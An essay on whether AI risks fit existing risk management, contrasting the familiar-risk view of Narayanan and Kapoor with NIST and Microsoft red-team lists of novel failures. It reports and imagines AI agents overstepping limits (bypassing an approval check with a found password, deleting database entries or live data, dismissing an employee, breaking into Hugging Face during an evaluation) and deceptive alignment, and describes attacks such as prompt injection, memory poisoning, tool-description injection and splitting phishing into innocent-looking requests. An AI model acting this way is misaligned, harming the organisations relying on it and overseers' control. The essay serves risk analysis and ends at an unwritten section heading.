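# Are AI Risks Familiar or New? What the Answer Means for Risk Management

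## What managing a risk involves, and what can be new about one

Risk management is the work an organisation does to foresee what could harm it or the people it affects, and to keep that harm within limits it has chosen. Banks, hospitals, airlines and government departments all follow much the same cycle of steps. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether that cycle and their existing protective measures will also work for AI. On the familiar-risk view, most near-term AI risks are known kinds of risk that existing measures can manage. On the novel-risk view, AI fails in ways those measures do not cover, so it needs its own. People who take the extension view would keep existing risk management and add AI-specific parts where it falls short.

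### Three questions and a cycle

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces the analysis of a risk to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer to the first question is a scenario. A risk is then the list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common habit of multiplying probability by damage to get a single number. Suppose one company loses £20,000 to petty fraud every year, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing £2 million. Both lose £20,000 a year on average, but the first can pay out of its budget, while the second may go bankrupt.

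The usual cycle for acting on the answers comes from *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization that offers guidance for any type of risk in any industry. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and monitors the result.

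An imaginary manufacturer pays several hundred suppliers by bank transfer and worries about payment fraud. To identify the risk, its finance manager writes down how the company could lose money this way. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, a UK government handbook for British public bodies, recommends stating a risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. "We might lose money" gives only the consequence. A more useful entry gives all three: a fraudster sends a forged email in a supplier's name; a clerk changes the supplier's bank details and pays the next invoice to the fraudster; the company loses the money and still owes the supplier. This is one failure mode of the payment process, or one way it can go wrong. Another is a dishonest employee inventing a supplier. The loss may be the same size, but a measure that stops the forger may not stop the employee.

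The next step is analysis. From its records, the manufacturer finds that it receives about ten forged emails a year and that two succeed, at an average cost of £40,000 each, so it loses roughly £80,000 a year. Its largest invoice is £2 million, so the worst credible loss is far larger than the average one.

The directors evaluate these figures by comparing them with the company's risk tolerance. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI guidance, defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The directors will accept up to £10,000 a year in fraud losses and no single loss above £250,000, and this risk exceeds both limits. They could avoid it by stopping the activity, share it through a contract, or reduce its likelihood or consequences. A manufacturer cannot stop paying suppliers, so the company turns to controls.

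A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. As a preventive control, a clerk at the manufacturer rings the supplier on a number already on file before changing any bank details. For detection, software flags the first payment to any new account, and a second clerk compares each day's payments with the invoices. To limit the damage, the company caps transfers at £200,000 a day unless a director lifts the cap, and arranges with its bank to recall suspect payments within hours. Each control has an owner, a named person who keeps it working and answers for it when it lapses. In the UK government's model, the managers who run an activity own its risks and operate the controls day to day, a risk or compliance team supports and checks them, and internal auditors independently assess the whole arrangement.

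Suppose the phone call stops nine in ten of the frauds that used to succeed. The expected loss falls to £8,000 a year, and the cap limits the loss on any one day. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is the residual risk. Here it is within the directors' tolerance, so they accept it, though it will not reach zero. Kaplan and Garrick compared crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The ocean is the same hazard in both cases, and the liner is a safeguard that makes the risk small but doesn't eliminate it.

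The manager monitors the risk to check whether all this still holds. ISO 31000 notes that controls may not always have the effect their designers assumed, and the UK government adds that a control can bring risks of its own. For instance, a fraudster now has a reason to alter the file of suppliers' phone numbers. When the manager finds that a control isn't working as intended or has created a new risk, the cycle starts again.

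Two design rules from computer security recur in arguments about AI. Least privilege gives a person or program only the access its task requires, so a clerk who enters invoices cannot also change bank details. Defence in depth uses several controls against the same harm, so that one failure is not enough to cause it. If a forged request gets past the phone call one time in ten, and past a second approver one time in ten, it gets past both one time in a hundred, provided the two checks fail independently. A second approver who only looks for the first clerk's signature adds little protection.

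### Language models, agents, and who holds the risk

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it on a vast body of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes advanced models as "grown" from data and computing power, which leaves developers without a complete blueprint of a model's internal logic. When a model gives a bad answer, there is usually no single faulty line to fix, whereas a programmer who wrote the rule "reject any invoice without an order number" into ordinary software can find that line and change it.

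An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to complete a task. Typically, software gives a language model a description of the task and the available tools. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the task ends. The manufacturer might use an agent to read incoming invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments. If the agent has access to the bank account, misreading an invoice can lead to a wrong payment, whereas the same mistake by a chat assistant produces a wrong sentence, which an employee may catch.

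A developer is the company that trains a model, and a deployer is a company that uses the model in its own work or products. (The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for roughly the first role. The definition reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur also includes a firm that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name.) Developers and deployers see different parts of the risk. A developer can retrain or withdraw the model but, as NIST observes, often does not know how customers will use it. A deployer knows the use and decides what the system may access, but may not know how the developer measured the model's risks. NIST also warns that deployers may not realise that their use carries risks the developer never considered.

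Standards do not always mean the same thing by "risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts ISO 31000, which concerns effects on an organisation's own objectives, with safety standards, which concern harm to people. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants may do the employer little harm but deprive an applicant of a career. A company that counts only its own losses could follow every step of the risk management cycle and still record that risk as low.

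### Four senses of "new"

People who call a risk new may mean any of several things, and the difference affects what a company should do.

The harm itself can be new. The usual AI example is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. Insurers and safety engineers have no past cases of it to consult.

More often, calling a risk new means that its cause is new. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and the manufacturer's AI agent follows it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The company loses money to ordinary payment fraud, but this method did not exist when a clerk read the invoices.

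Speed or scale can also turn a known problem into a different one. A clerk who misunderstands a tax rule gets a few dozen invoices wrong before a colleague notices, whereas an AI agent with the same misunderstanding can get thousands wrong overnight. NC State's *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*, a summary of research on how companies deal with the unexpected, gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, in which a 14-metre wave overwhelmed the plant's seawall and emergency systems.

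Finally, the actor can be new. Suppose an AI agent told to clear a backlog of invoices gets past an approval check by using a password from a shared file. This is neither an attack by an outsider nor theft by an employee. Many controls on staff work partly because people fear dismissal or prosecution, and neither threat has an obvious counterpart for software.

These can occur together. According to NC State's summary, Boeing changed so much at once in its 787 airliner that problems it might have managed one at a time combined to cause seven delays and later, after battery fires, a months-long grounding of the fleet.

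Whether a risk is new also depends on what the person or organisation facing it already knows. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a man in Los Angeles who saw no danger in opening his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. ISO's *Risk management* (2023), a companion to ISO 31000 on emerging risks, covers any risk that an organisation has not previously recognised or experienced, as well as familiar risks in settings where existing knowledge does not apply. A law firm using its first AI agent may not know what a fast machine error looks like, whereas a bank that has run automated trading for decades does.

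### What each step leans on

Novelty makes a risk harder to manage because every step of the cycle relies on existing knowledge. The manufacturer's fraud risk was easy to manage largely because other people had already encountered it.

| Step | What it leans on | In the payment-fraud case | If that support is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Known causes and past incidents | Forged emails have fooled clerks before | The risk may never reach the list |
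| Analyse | A record of losses | Ten attempts a year, of which two succeed at £40,000 each | Likelihood and damage rest on judgement |
| Evaluate | An estimate to compare with tolerance | £80,000 a year against a limit of £10,000 | Directors cannot tell which side of the limit they are on |
| Treat | Controls tested against the same cause | The phone call to the supplier | The company buys a control without knowing whether it works |
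| Monitor | Known warning signs | A first payment to a new account | The first sign may be the loss itself |

ISO's companion document acknowledges that, with emerging risks, organisations often cannot at first form scenarios, estimate likelihood, anticipate consequences or identify controls. Robert Kaplan (not the Kaplan of 1981), Leonard and Mikes go further in *Novel Risks* (2020), arguing that routine risk management often keeps companies from recognising a novel risk at all, because managers who have completed the routine believe they have dealt with the danger. The company histories they use elsewhere, including Boeing's, make this plausible but give little idea of how often it happens.

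The method can still be used when data are missing. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" line to the list of scenarios, to cover everything nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability too. The fact that no such event has happened yet is always some evidence about that probability, but it is stronger evidence after forty years of operation than after one. Touzet and colleagues count the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI. ISO more modestly advises studying similar risks that people understand better.

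A risk that is new in one sense may also leave in place most of what risk management relies on. When hidden text in an invoice misdirects the manufacturer's agent, the company still knows what a lost payment costs, and the daily cap applies whatever caused the transfer. But the company can no longer rely on its old figure of ten attempts a year, or on the phone call, because a clerk makes it only when someone asks to change a supplier's details. If the problem is the agent's speed, the end-of-day comparison comes too late, but the cap still applies. For a wholly new harm, there may be no loss record, tested control or agreed warning sign.

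The dispute over AI is therefore about which of these supports AI removes, and for whom. The manufacturer can still consult its loss records and put a limit on its own bank account, but the company that developed its agent's model can do neither, and has to judge the risk across thousands of deployments that it mostly cannot see.

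## The case that most AI risks are familiar

People who hold the familiar-risk view think AI leaves most of these supports in place. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued for this view at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan said they never had in mind something as mundane as a hammer or a toothbrush.

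They claim that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, assign no probabilities to it, and do not cover military AI. They wrote mainly for policymakers, but each step of the argument also gives a company a reason to expect its existing controls to work on AI.

### Old harms in regulated industries

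Narayanan and Kapoor sort AI risks into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and systemic harms such as inequality, job losses, and mass surveillance. Misalignment, in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody meant any harm, is the hardest of the five to fit into their argument. The other four have long histories outside AI.

In an AI arms race, competitors deploy ever more powerful systems with too little oversight because the careful ones fear losing to the careless. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines had similar races in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They could neglect safety because the harm fell on workers and customers, who could not easily judge the danger. Regulators have since learned to make companies answer for such harm through inspections, liability and labelling, and Narayanan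 and Kapoor argue that the race stops once they do. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Cruise put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety contributed to these failures, though a handful of companies is a small sample.

People who argue from history that most AI risks are familiar acknowledge social media as a counterexample. Social media companies competed at the expense of safety, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them. Investigators can usually establish whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still dispute which harms to attribute to a recommendation algorithm. The historical argument is therefore strongest for AI products whose failures people can see and trace.

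Most high-risk sectors already have heavy regulation, which applies whether or not a company uses AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, including those with AI in them. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards instead of relaxing them to encourage its use. Where existing rules proved too weak, regulators added to them. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

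The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, takes much the same position. In 2025 it said it did not plan to write extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing rules. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their parts of the business. Both obligations apply whatever technology a firm uses. If a bank's chatbot misleads a customer about a loan, the bank is as responsible as it would be if an employee had misled them.

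The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised this approach in its January 2026 report *Artificial intelligence in financial services*. The MPs concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what would happen. They wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they answer for. They also called for stress tests simulating an AI-driven market shock, and urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

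The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. The MPs did not ask for a separate AI rulebook, and the power to designate suppliers already existed. They complained that firms could not tell what the consumer rules required. A rule can cover AI and still give a company little help in choosing a control. For example, an executive responsible for an AI lending model needs to know how well people at the bank must understand it, and cannot tell this from the words "good outcomes".

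The stress tests and the designation power address a different problem, correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same underlying model. Fifty banks could each satisfy the Consumer Duty and still all depend on one supplier. The familiar-risk view is weaker here, at least for a company that manages its risks alone, because a bank can't tell from its own records how many others would fail on the same day.

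### Trust earned on smaller jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor's third step is about how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would then shut it down and have it redesigned, so it would never reach a job where taking orders literally could cause a disaster.

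The manufacturer from the payment-fraud example could introduce its invoice agent in stages. For the first three months, the agent would only draft payments, and a clerk would approve each one. It would then pay invoices under £500 without approval, and later those under £5,000. If it confused suppliers with similar names, the company would discover the problem after losing a few hundred pounds.

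As evidence that organisations behave like this, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list they helped compile of about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety, because it is harder to anticipate how a more complex model will behave in every setting where people might use it. They also expect market pressure to improve safety, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

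Narayanan's July 2026 talk supplied newer evidence. Most tests of AI agents report only accuracy. An agent that scores 70% may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and no others. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unattended work. Narayanan's team therefore measured reliability separately, testing whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell afterwards whether they had succeeded, and failed in ways that people could undo. Across models that three leading developers had released over roughly two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that, for now, a company can combine any two of general-purpose ability, high-stakes work and full automation in an agent, but not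 all three.

That gives a careful company good reason to move slowly, but not all companies are careful. In the same talk, Narayanan described many that had rushed to automate business processes with agents and then run into limits, costs and even legal liability, for example when an agent deleted live data.

An older case in the 2025 essay also counts against the argument. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model had partly learned to predict a diagnosis from the treatment that followed it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why caution is sensible. But hospitals were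 already using the tool on patients when its weakness was discovered, so in this case they gave a system a consequential job before it had proved reliable.

### Defences downstream of the model

Many AI safety proposals rely on training a model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this cannot be the main defence against misuse, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or other access. The attacker can split the work into requests that each look innocent to the model.

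| Step in the attack | What the model sees | What can stop the attack at or after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Gather details about employees from social media | Ordinary research | Security training, including what staff post in public |
| Write a personal, persuasive email | Marketing copy | Filters that detect suspicious patterns; a wary reader |
| Lead the employee to a fake login page | A routine web page | Browser warnings about malicious sites |
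| Use the stolen password | Nothing, if the attacker does this by hand | Operating-system limits on what the account can reach |

Only the attacker's own code, which links the steps together, shows that the requests form an attack. A developer can't train the model to refuse the attacker's requests for persuasive emails without also blocking honest marketers. The developer could give the model more context for judging the user's intentions, such as the user's files and messages, but this would violate the principle of least privilege and create a new store of personal data for attackers to steal.

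Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. Security teams developed email filters and browser warnings over decades to stop human fraudsters, and these work on the message itself, whoever or whatever wrote it. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend stopping bioweapons at the point where someone orders the materials, and stopping cyberattacks by finding and fixing weaknesses in software. They still see value in training the model itself, which in their view has reduced harmful and biased outputs and slows down casual attackers.

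They add that existing defences need adapting and strengthening, as the manufacturer's example illustrates. When it received ten forged emails a year, phoning suppliers kept its expected loss to £8,000 a year. Suppose fraudsters with language models now send a hundred a year, all as convincing as before. The phone calls still stop the same share of them, but ten times as many get through, so the expected loss is back at £80,000. The harm is familiar and the control works as well as before, but the expected loss is again far above the £10,000 a year that the company's directors will tolerate.

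Downstream defences also apply to a company's own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods that engineers use elsewhere: least privilege, circuit breakers, fail-safes that return a faulty system to a safe state, and designs that let people reverse an action. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every step, arguing that in most settings the person ends up approving steps without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor.

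### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

Many AI researchers worry that misalignment could lead to catastrophe. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips gains control of the world's resources and uses them all, including the ones people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a speculative risk, using "speculative" in a specific sense.

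Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from stochastic uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. This uncertainty was epistemic. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, so the true chance was 0% or 100%, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements. Further observations settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is an example of stochastic uncertainty. If an analyst puts that risk at 10% over the next decade, more observation will not help much, because the outcome depends on events and decisions that have not happened yet.

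The paper calls a risk speculative if people do not know whether its true level is zero and could find out through research. YR4 was speculative in this sense, but nuclear war is not. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative because it rests on assumptions about how AI systems behave and how organisations use them, which researchers can investigate. The paper therefore argues that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

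The definition does not depend on the size of the risk. Astronomers tracked YR4 closely because a 2% chance of a large impact was worth taking seriously until they could rule it out. A speculative risk may also need precautions if people must decide before the research is finished.

Another weakness of the asteroid comparison is that developers keep replacing their models, whereas an asteroid stays the same while astronomers measure it. If researchers showed that one model would never seek power, they would still have to show the same for its successor. How a model behaves is a matter for research, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but what developers will build and what companies will let models do are closer to the nuclear case.

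### Restrict AI, or build resilience?

The dispute over government policy sharpened in May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that abilities which surprise even their developers set AI apart from earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan took Thompson to be defending restrictions on what AI companies may release, and replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

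An extraordinary measure, as they define it, tends to have three features. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing before a model's release ranks low on this scale, while requiring a licence for every new model would rank much higher.

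Their practical objection is that restrictions on AI would not work for long. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the leading companies, so a restriction delays the spread of AI by a few months unless governments keep tightening it.

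Kapoor and Narayanan also appeal to history. The US government once treated encryption software as a danger because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Officials put export controls on it, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let the government read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the historical evidence is mixed. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance.

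Kapoor and Narayanan use fuzzers as an example of a dangerous tool that governments left alone. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs until something fails, which may reveal a flaw an attacker could use. For years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them for free. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because a company can run a fuzzer with full access to its own systems, which an outsider lacks. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models that find flaws should need harsher treatment.

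One answer is that a fuzzer only finds the flaw, and a skilled person still has to turn it into an attack. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published by the same two authors in September 2026, moves closer to that answer. It calls cyberattack an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously, and accepts that advances in agents might give attackers the advantage.

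They recommend resilience instead of restrictions, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. For cybersecurity, this means using AI to look for weaknesses in hospitals, schools, power grids and small businesses as well as in technology companies, and paying outside experts who report flaws. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would still be useful if the next attack didn't involve AI. A company can apply the same reasoning to its own spending, since tested backups help after a fire, a human intrusion or an AI agent's deletion of the wrong database.

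### Attackers, deceptive systems and careless developers

*AI as Normal Technology* bases much of its reassurance on how slowly organisations adopt new tools, but this slowness doesn't restrain criminals. A bank may spend two years deciding whether to use an AI agent, while a fraudster can start on the day a model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how much society invests in resilience.

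They also concede that governments have invested too little, and describe the policy record as "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at any of these. So, by their own account, most of the defence they recommend has yet to be built. A company can strengthen its own email filters and payment checks whatever the government does, but it can't strengthen the defences of the hospital, power supplier or local authority it depends on.

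Gradual trust has a different weakness. Suppose the manufacturer's agent pays 500 small invoices without supervision and gets every one right. An agent that made random mistakes on one payment in a hundred would have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a record, so the directors can be fairly confident that theirs is more accurate than that. But an agent that handled small payments correctly and misdirected large ones would have the same perfect record, even after 5,000 small payments. It might misdirect the large ones because they go to foreign suppliers whose invoices use a layout it has never seen.

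A more troubling version is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to follow its developer's intentions during tests and early use, then behaves harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, for developers to work on before release and throughout use. They note that tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluation, and that better AI can help detect deception as well as carry it out. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, which employers can't do with a deceitful employee. The downstream controls remain in place if detection fails.

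This reply no longer rests on the system's good record but on inspection and downstream controls. That is sound, but an engineering problem can still be unsolved when a company has to decide. The manufacturer's downstream controls are strong up to a point. The £200,000 daily cap on transfers limits the damage whether the agent is confused, hijacked or deceptive. But a director has to lift the cap to pay the largest invoice, which is £2 million, so the company depends on the director's own check when the most money is at stake.

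Some of the most extreme misalignment scenarios involve AI systems that own companies and hire and fire the staff. In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan objected that such a world would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems were aligned. The task, in Narayanan's view, is to stop anyone from handing over that much power, which will take hard political work. Narayanan also said in the talk that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with past patterns, such as AI systems building better versions of themselves.

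Kapoor and Narayanan changed their view most in the September 2026 essay, which they wrote after several incidents in which developers lost control of their own agents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems, had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a developer is still building and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

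The admission about testing calls into question gradual trust's assumption that a system can do little harm before somebody gives it an important job, because an agent under evaluation has no job yet. Kapoor and Narayanan still believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they are no longer confident that companies will use those methods. A company that buys a model therefore has less reason to assume that its developer took ordinary care, and more reason to ask for evidence. They also say that as agents become more capable, known methods will not be enough without further research. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves.

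They maintain that much of the original argument has held up, especially their expectation that dangerous behaviour would develop gradually and in public view. The agents in these incidents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence that warnings can arrive early, but it comes only from incidents that somebody noticed, so it leaves out any agent that hid its actions well.

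## The case that AI fails in new ways

People who hold the novel-risk view can accept most of this history. They argue that every control relies on assumptions about the thing it controls, which people rarely write down because they have always been true. In their view, AI makes several of these assumptions false at once, so controls that normally compensate for one another's failures fail together.

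Suppose the manufacturer puts three controls on the agent that matches its invoices to orders. It tests the agent on last year's invoices, tracks the share of invoices matched each day, and has a second agent review the work. If the controls failed independently, very few errors would get past all three.

But suppose the agent has learned to attach any puzzling invoice to the nearest order. The test did not reveal this habit because few of last year's invoices were puzzling. The daily figure rises because forced matches count as matches. The second agent runs on the same model and accepts the same shortcut. Most of these errors get through, although all three controls are working as designed.

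### What NIST and Microsoft count as new

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations in any industry, calls the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique". Its Appendix B lists fourteen risks that are new or greater compared with traditional software.

| Subject | NIST's entries | What controls on ordinary software usually assume |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training data may not represent the setting where the system works; systems depend on large, complex datasets; datasets go stale or lose their original context | Behaviour depends on code, which stays the same until someone edits it |
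| Training and size | Changes during training can fundamentally alter performance; systems may have trillions of decision points; reusing pre-trained models adds statistical uncertainty | A small change has a small effect that engineers can trace |
| Behaviour in use | Failure modes of emergent properties are hard to predict; performance drifts, so systems need more maintenance; side effects are hard to predict or detect | Engineers can list in advance how the system may fail |
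| Checking | Systems are opaque and results hard to reproduce; testing and documentation standards are immature; testers struggle to decide what to test | Testers know what to check and can repeat the check |
| Wider effects | Combining data increases privacy risk; computing has environmental costs | Separate pieces of data reveal little, and running the software costs little |

NIST also says that earlier frameworks fell short in five ways. They could not adequately manage harmful bias, deal with the risks of generative AI, fully address attacks on machine-learning systems, or account for the many new points at which an attacker can reach or abuse an AI system. They also did not cover models that a company gets from someone else and uses for purposes they weren't trained for, as many deployers do.

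The phrase "new or greater" does not specify how many of the fourteen risks are new in kind. NIST also lists privacy and environmental impact as examples of risks that AI shares with other software, and in the same framework it tells organisations to manage AI risks as part of their wider risk management. Appendix B therefore supports the claim that AI is harder to test and predict, but not the conclusion that a company needs a separate system for managing AI risks.

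NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor for public comment, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The same term appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. The three agencies conclude that incidents with agents confirm the importance of traditional cybersecurity but also raise new problems, mainly because agents act on their own and the best ones are skilled at hacking.

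Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, drew up a more specific list in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 27 failure modes of agents, 10 novel and 17 existing.

One new failure is an agent putting its objective ahead of safety. In one example, an agent assigned to add entries to a database finds the storage almost full and deletes all the existing entries to make room. Another failure is impersonation, as when an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has an agent by that name, and the other agents send their work to the impostor.

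Memory poisoning is one of the existing failures. An attacker plants a note in an agent's stored memory with instructions to send the attacker a copy of every email, and the agent follows them each time it recalls the note. Excessive agency is another. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee.

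"Existing" here means that people have already seen the failure in other AI systems, not that companies knew it from ordinary software or staff. The count of 10 novel failures to 17 existing ones therefore supports the familiar-risk view less than it seems to. Prompt injection counts as existing, for instance, although human staff never faced it. On the other hand, some of the novel failures look old. The "security_agent" impersonation, for example, resembles a long-standing fraud, posing as a colleague.

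Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven more failure modes after a year of attacks on working agents, and it describes one as wholly new. In that one, an attacker hides instructions in the plain-language descriptions that agents read of the tools they can use. The attacker doesn't need to touch any code, so a scan for malicious code finds nothing. Another addition resembles a known fault in ordinary software. A compromised agent claims permissions it does not have, and the agent supervising it does not check the claim.

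The red team most consistently exploited human approval, a weakness it had classed as existing rather than new. Attackers split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless, or sent so many requests that people stopped reading them. Existing weaknesses can therefore still defeat a control that companies rely on.

### Behaviour without a specification

A specification states what a program should do in each situation. If the rule is "reject any invoice without an order number", a tester knows to try an invoice with a number, one without, and one with a number in the wrong format. The tester can also read the code to confirm that no invoice can bypass this check. Much of software safety consists of comparing a program with its specification in this way.

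Nobody writes such rules for a language model, whose behaviour comes from its training. The manufacturer can instruct its agent to match each invoice to the right order, but that instruction doesn't say what to do with an invoice that covers two orders, or one from a supplier that has just merged with another. An experienced clerk would probably ask. The agent may ask or may guess, and the company can't find out which it will do by reading any document or code.

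The company can still test the agent on a sample. But even if the agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 150 errors on 50,000 invoices a year. As with a clean record on small payments, the result applies only to invoices like those the agent has already handled.

Test results also go out of date when a developer retrains a model, because improving its performance on one task may change its performance on others. An engineer who edits ordinary software can usually see which parts the edit affects and concentrate on testing those. Retraining can slightly alter billions of parameters, so a careful deployer has to repeat the whole test.

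The contrast with ordinary software is less sharp in practice, because few large programs have a complete specification either. But engineers can divide a conventional program into parts and specify each one, which they cannot yet do with a language model. A deployer can partly make up for this by putting exact rules around the agent. For instance, the payment software could refuse any payment that exceeds the order amount or goes to an account not on file. A tester can check these rules completely, but the rules would not stop the agent from paying for goods that never arrived.

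### Abilities that nobody planned

A language model acquires many abilities from the same general training, and its developer may discover some of them only afterwards. Accounting software, by contrast, cannot look for security flaws unless someone builds that function. NIST's term "emergent properties" covers abilities and behaviour that appear in large models without anyone designing them.

In a lecture at Oxford University, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Jack Clark (2026) listed what AI had achieved since 2023. AI systems had passed a bar exam, reached silver and then gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped to write new mathematical proofs, and found unknown flaws in software. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stressed that these achievements all came from one underlying technology.

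A risk manager's trouble starts with identifying risks, because companies usually list what could go wrong with a system by considering what it is for. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent can read a shared folder that contains an old program with a password in it. The first version cannot use the password, but after an update the agent can write a program that uses it to enter the payment system. The company has changed neither the agent's task nor its access, so nothing prompts anyone to look at the risk again.

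Least privilege would have helped by keeping the password out of the agent's reach. But companies often decide how strictly to limit access by judging what a person could do with it. Few would worry if a clerk who cannot program could open that folder.

Clark also observed that performance grows "somewhat predictably" with the computing power and data that developers invest. So a developer can expect its next model to be more capable without knowing which abilities it will have. A company doesn't need a new theory to plan for this. It can treat every update as a new system and review the system's access again, though this takes time.

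### How an agent learns to earn the wrong score

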